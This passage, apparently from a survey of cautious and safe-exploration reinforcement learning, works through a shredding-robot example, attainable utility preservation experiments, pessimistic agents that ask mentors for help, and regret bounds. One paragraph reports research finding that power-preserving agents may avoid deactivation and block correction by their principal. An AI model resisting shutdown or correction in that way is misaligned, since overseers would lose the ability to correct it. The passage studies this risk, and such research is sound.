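Suppose an office robot finds a pile of papers. Shredding them earns a reward of 1 on every later step if they are rubbish, which has probability 0.6, and −1 if they are records. With $\gamma = 0.99$, shredding at once has an expected return of 20. If the principal takes about 50 steps on average to tell the robot which they are ($p = 0.02$ per step), waiting for her is worth 40, so the robot should leave the papers alone. If she takes about 500 steps, waiting is worth only 10, and the robot shreds them.

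This caution depends on the robot's prior. If its hypotheses leave out the possibility that the papers are records, it expects 100 from shredding at once and 66 from waiting, so it shreds them. Learning the true objective after 50 steps would then be too late.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to avoid this dependence. It penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated reward functions, some of which may happen to reward keeping papers intact. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds where an agent could damage something on its way to a goal. They scored each agent as if it learned the true reward after ten steps. When the true reward included a penalty for the damage, AUP scored 472 points higher than an ordinary agent in one world and 495 higher in the other. When they reversed that reward's sign, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower.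 When they used each of 1,000 random reward functions as the true reward, AUP did better on 78 per cent of them in the first world but only 49 per cent in the second, and they don't know why.

The game also assumes that the agent cannot affect when or whether it learns the true reward. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that preserves its own power in a world it shares with people might prevent them from correcting it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. An agent that preserves its options may therefore prevent its principal from switching it off.

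### Is a very cautious agent still useful?

An agent that does nothing would avoid most disasters, so a safety guarantee means little unless the agent also gets something done. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. The betting agent at $\alpha = 0.03$ shows how this can happen, because it doesn't bet and so never finds out that most games are in its favour. A larger $\alpha$ would make it bet, but the theory doesn't determine which value is right.

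Agents with mentors can do better, because they can learn without taking the risk themselves. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking for help falls to zero, and give an example in which it outperforms a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter also conjecture that their agent would outperform people at harder tasks, since people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. Kosoy's agent can do well even with a mentor who chooses at random, as long as no action is fatal.

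These results may take a very long time to matter in practice. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long their agent needs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports that the cubes of the pessimistic imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite sum. An imitator could satisfy this condition and still ask about 14,000 questions in its first million steps. Kosoy's bound on lost reward shrinks with $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a planning horizon 10,000 times as long. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and favourable values for the other constants, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps.

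Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their guarantee weakens as the number of features needed to describe a state grows. With $n$ features, their bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

An infra-Bayesian agent is more cautious when its hypotheses guarantee less. If the commuter could count only on a chance of 0.25 per step, waiting would be worth at least 0.77 and she would walk, even on days when the buses run normally. More detailed hypotheses would let her wait more often but would also be more likely to be wrong.
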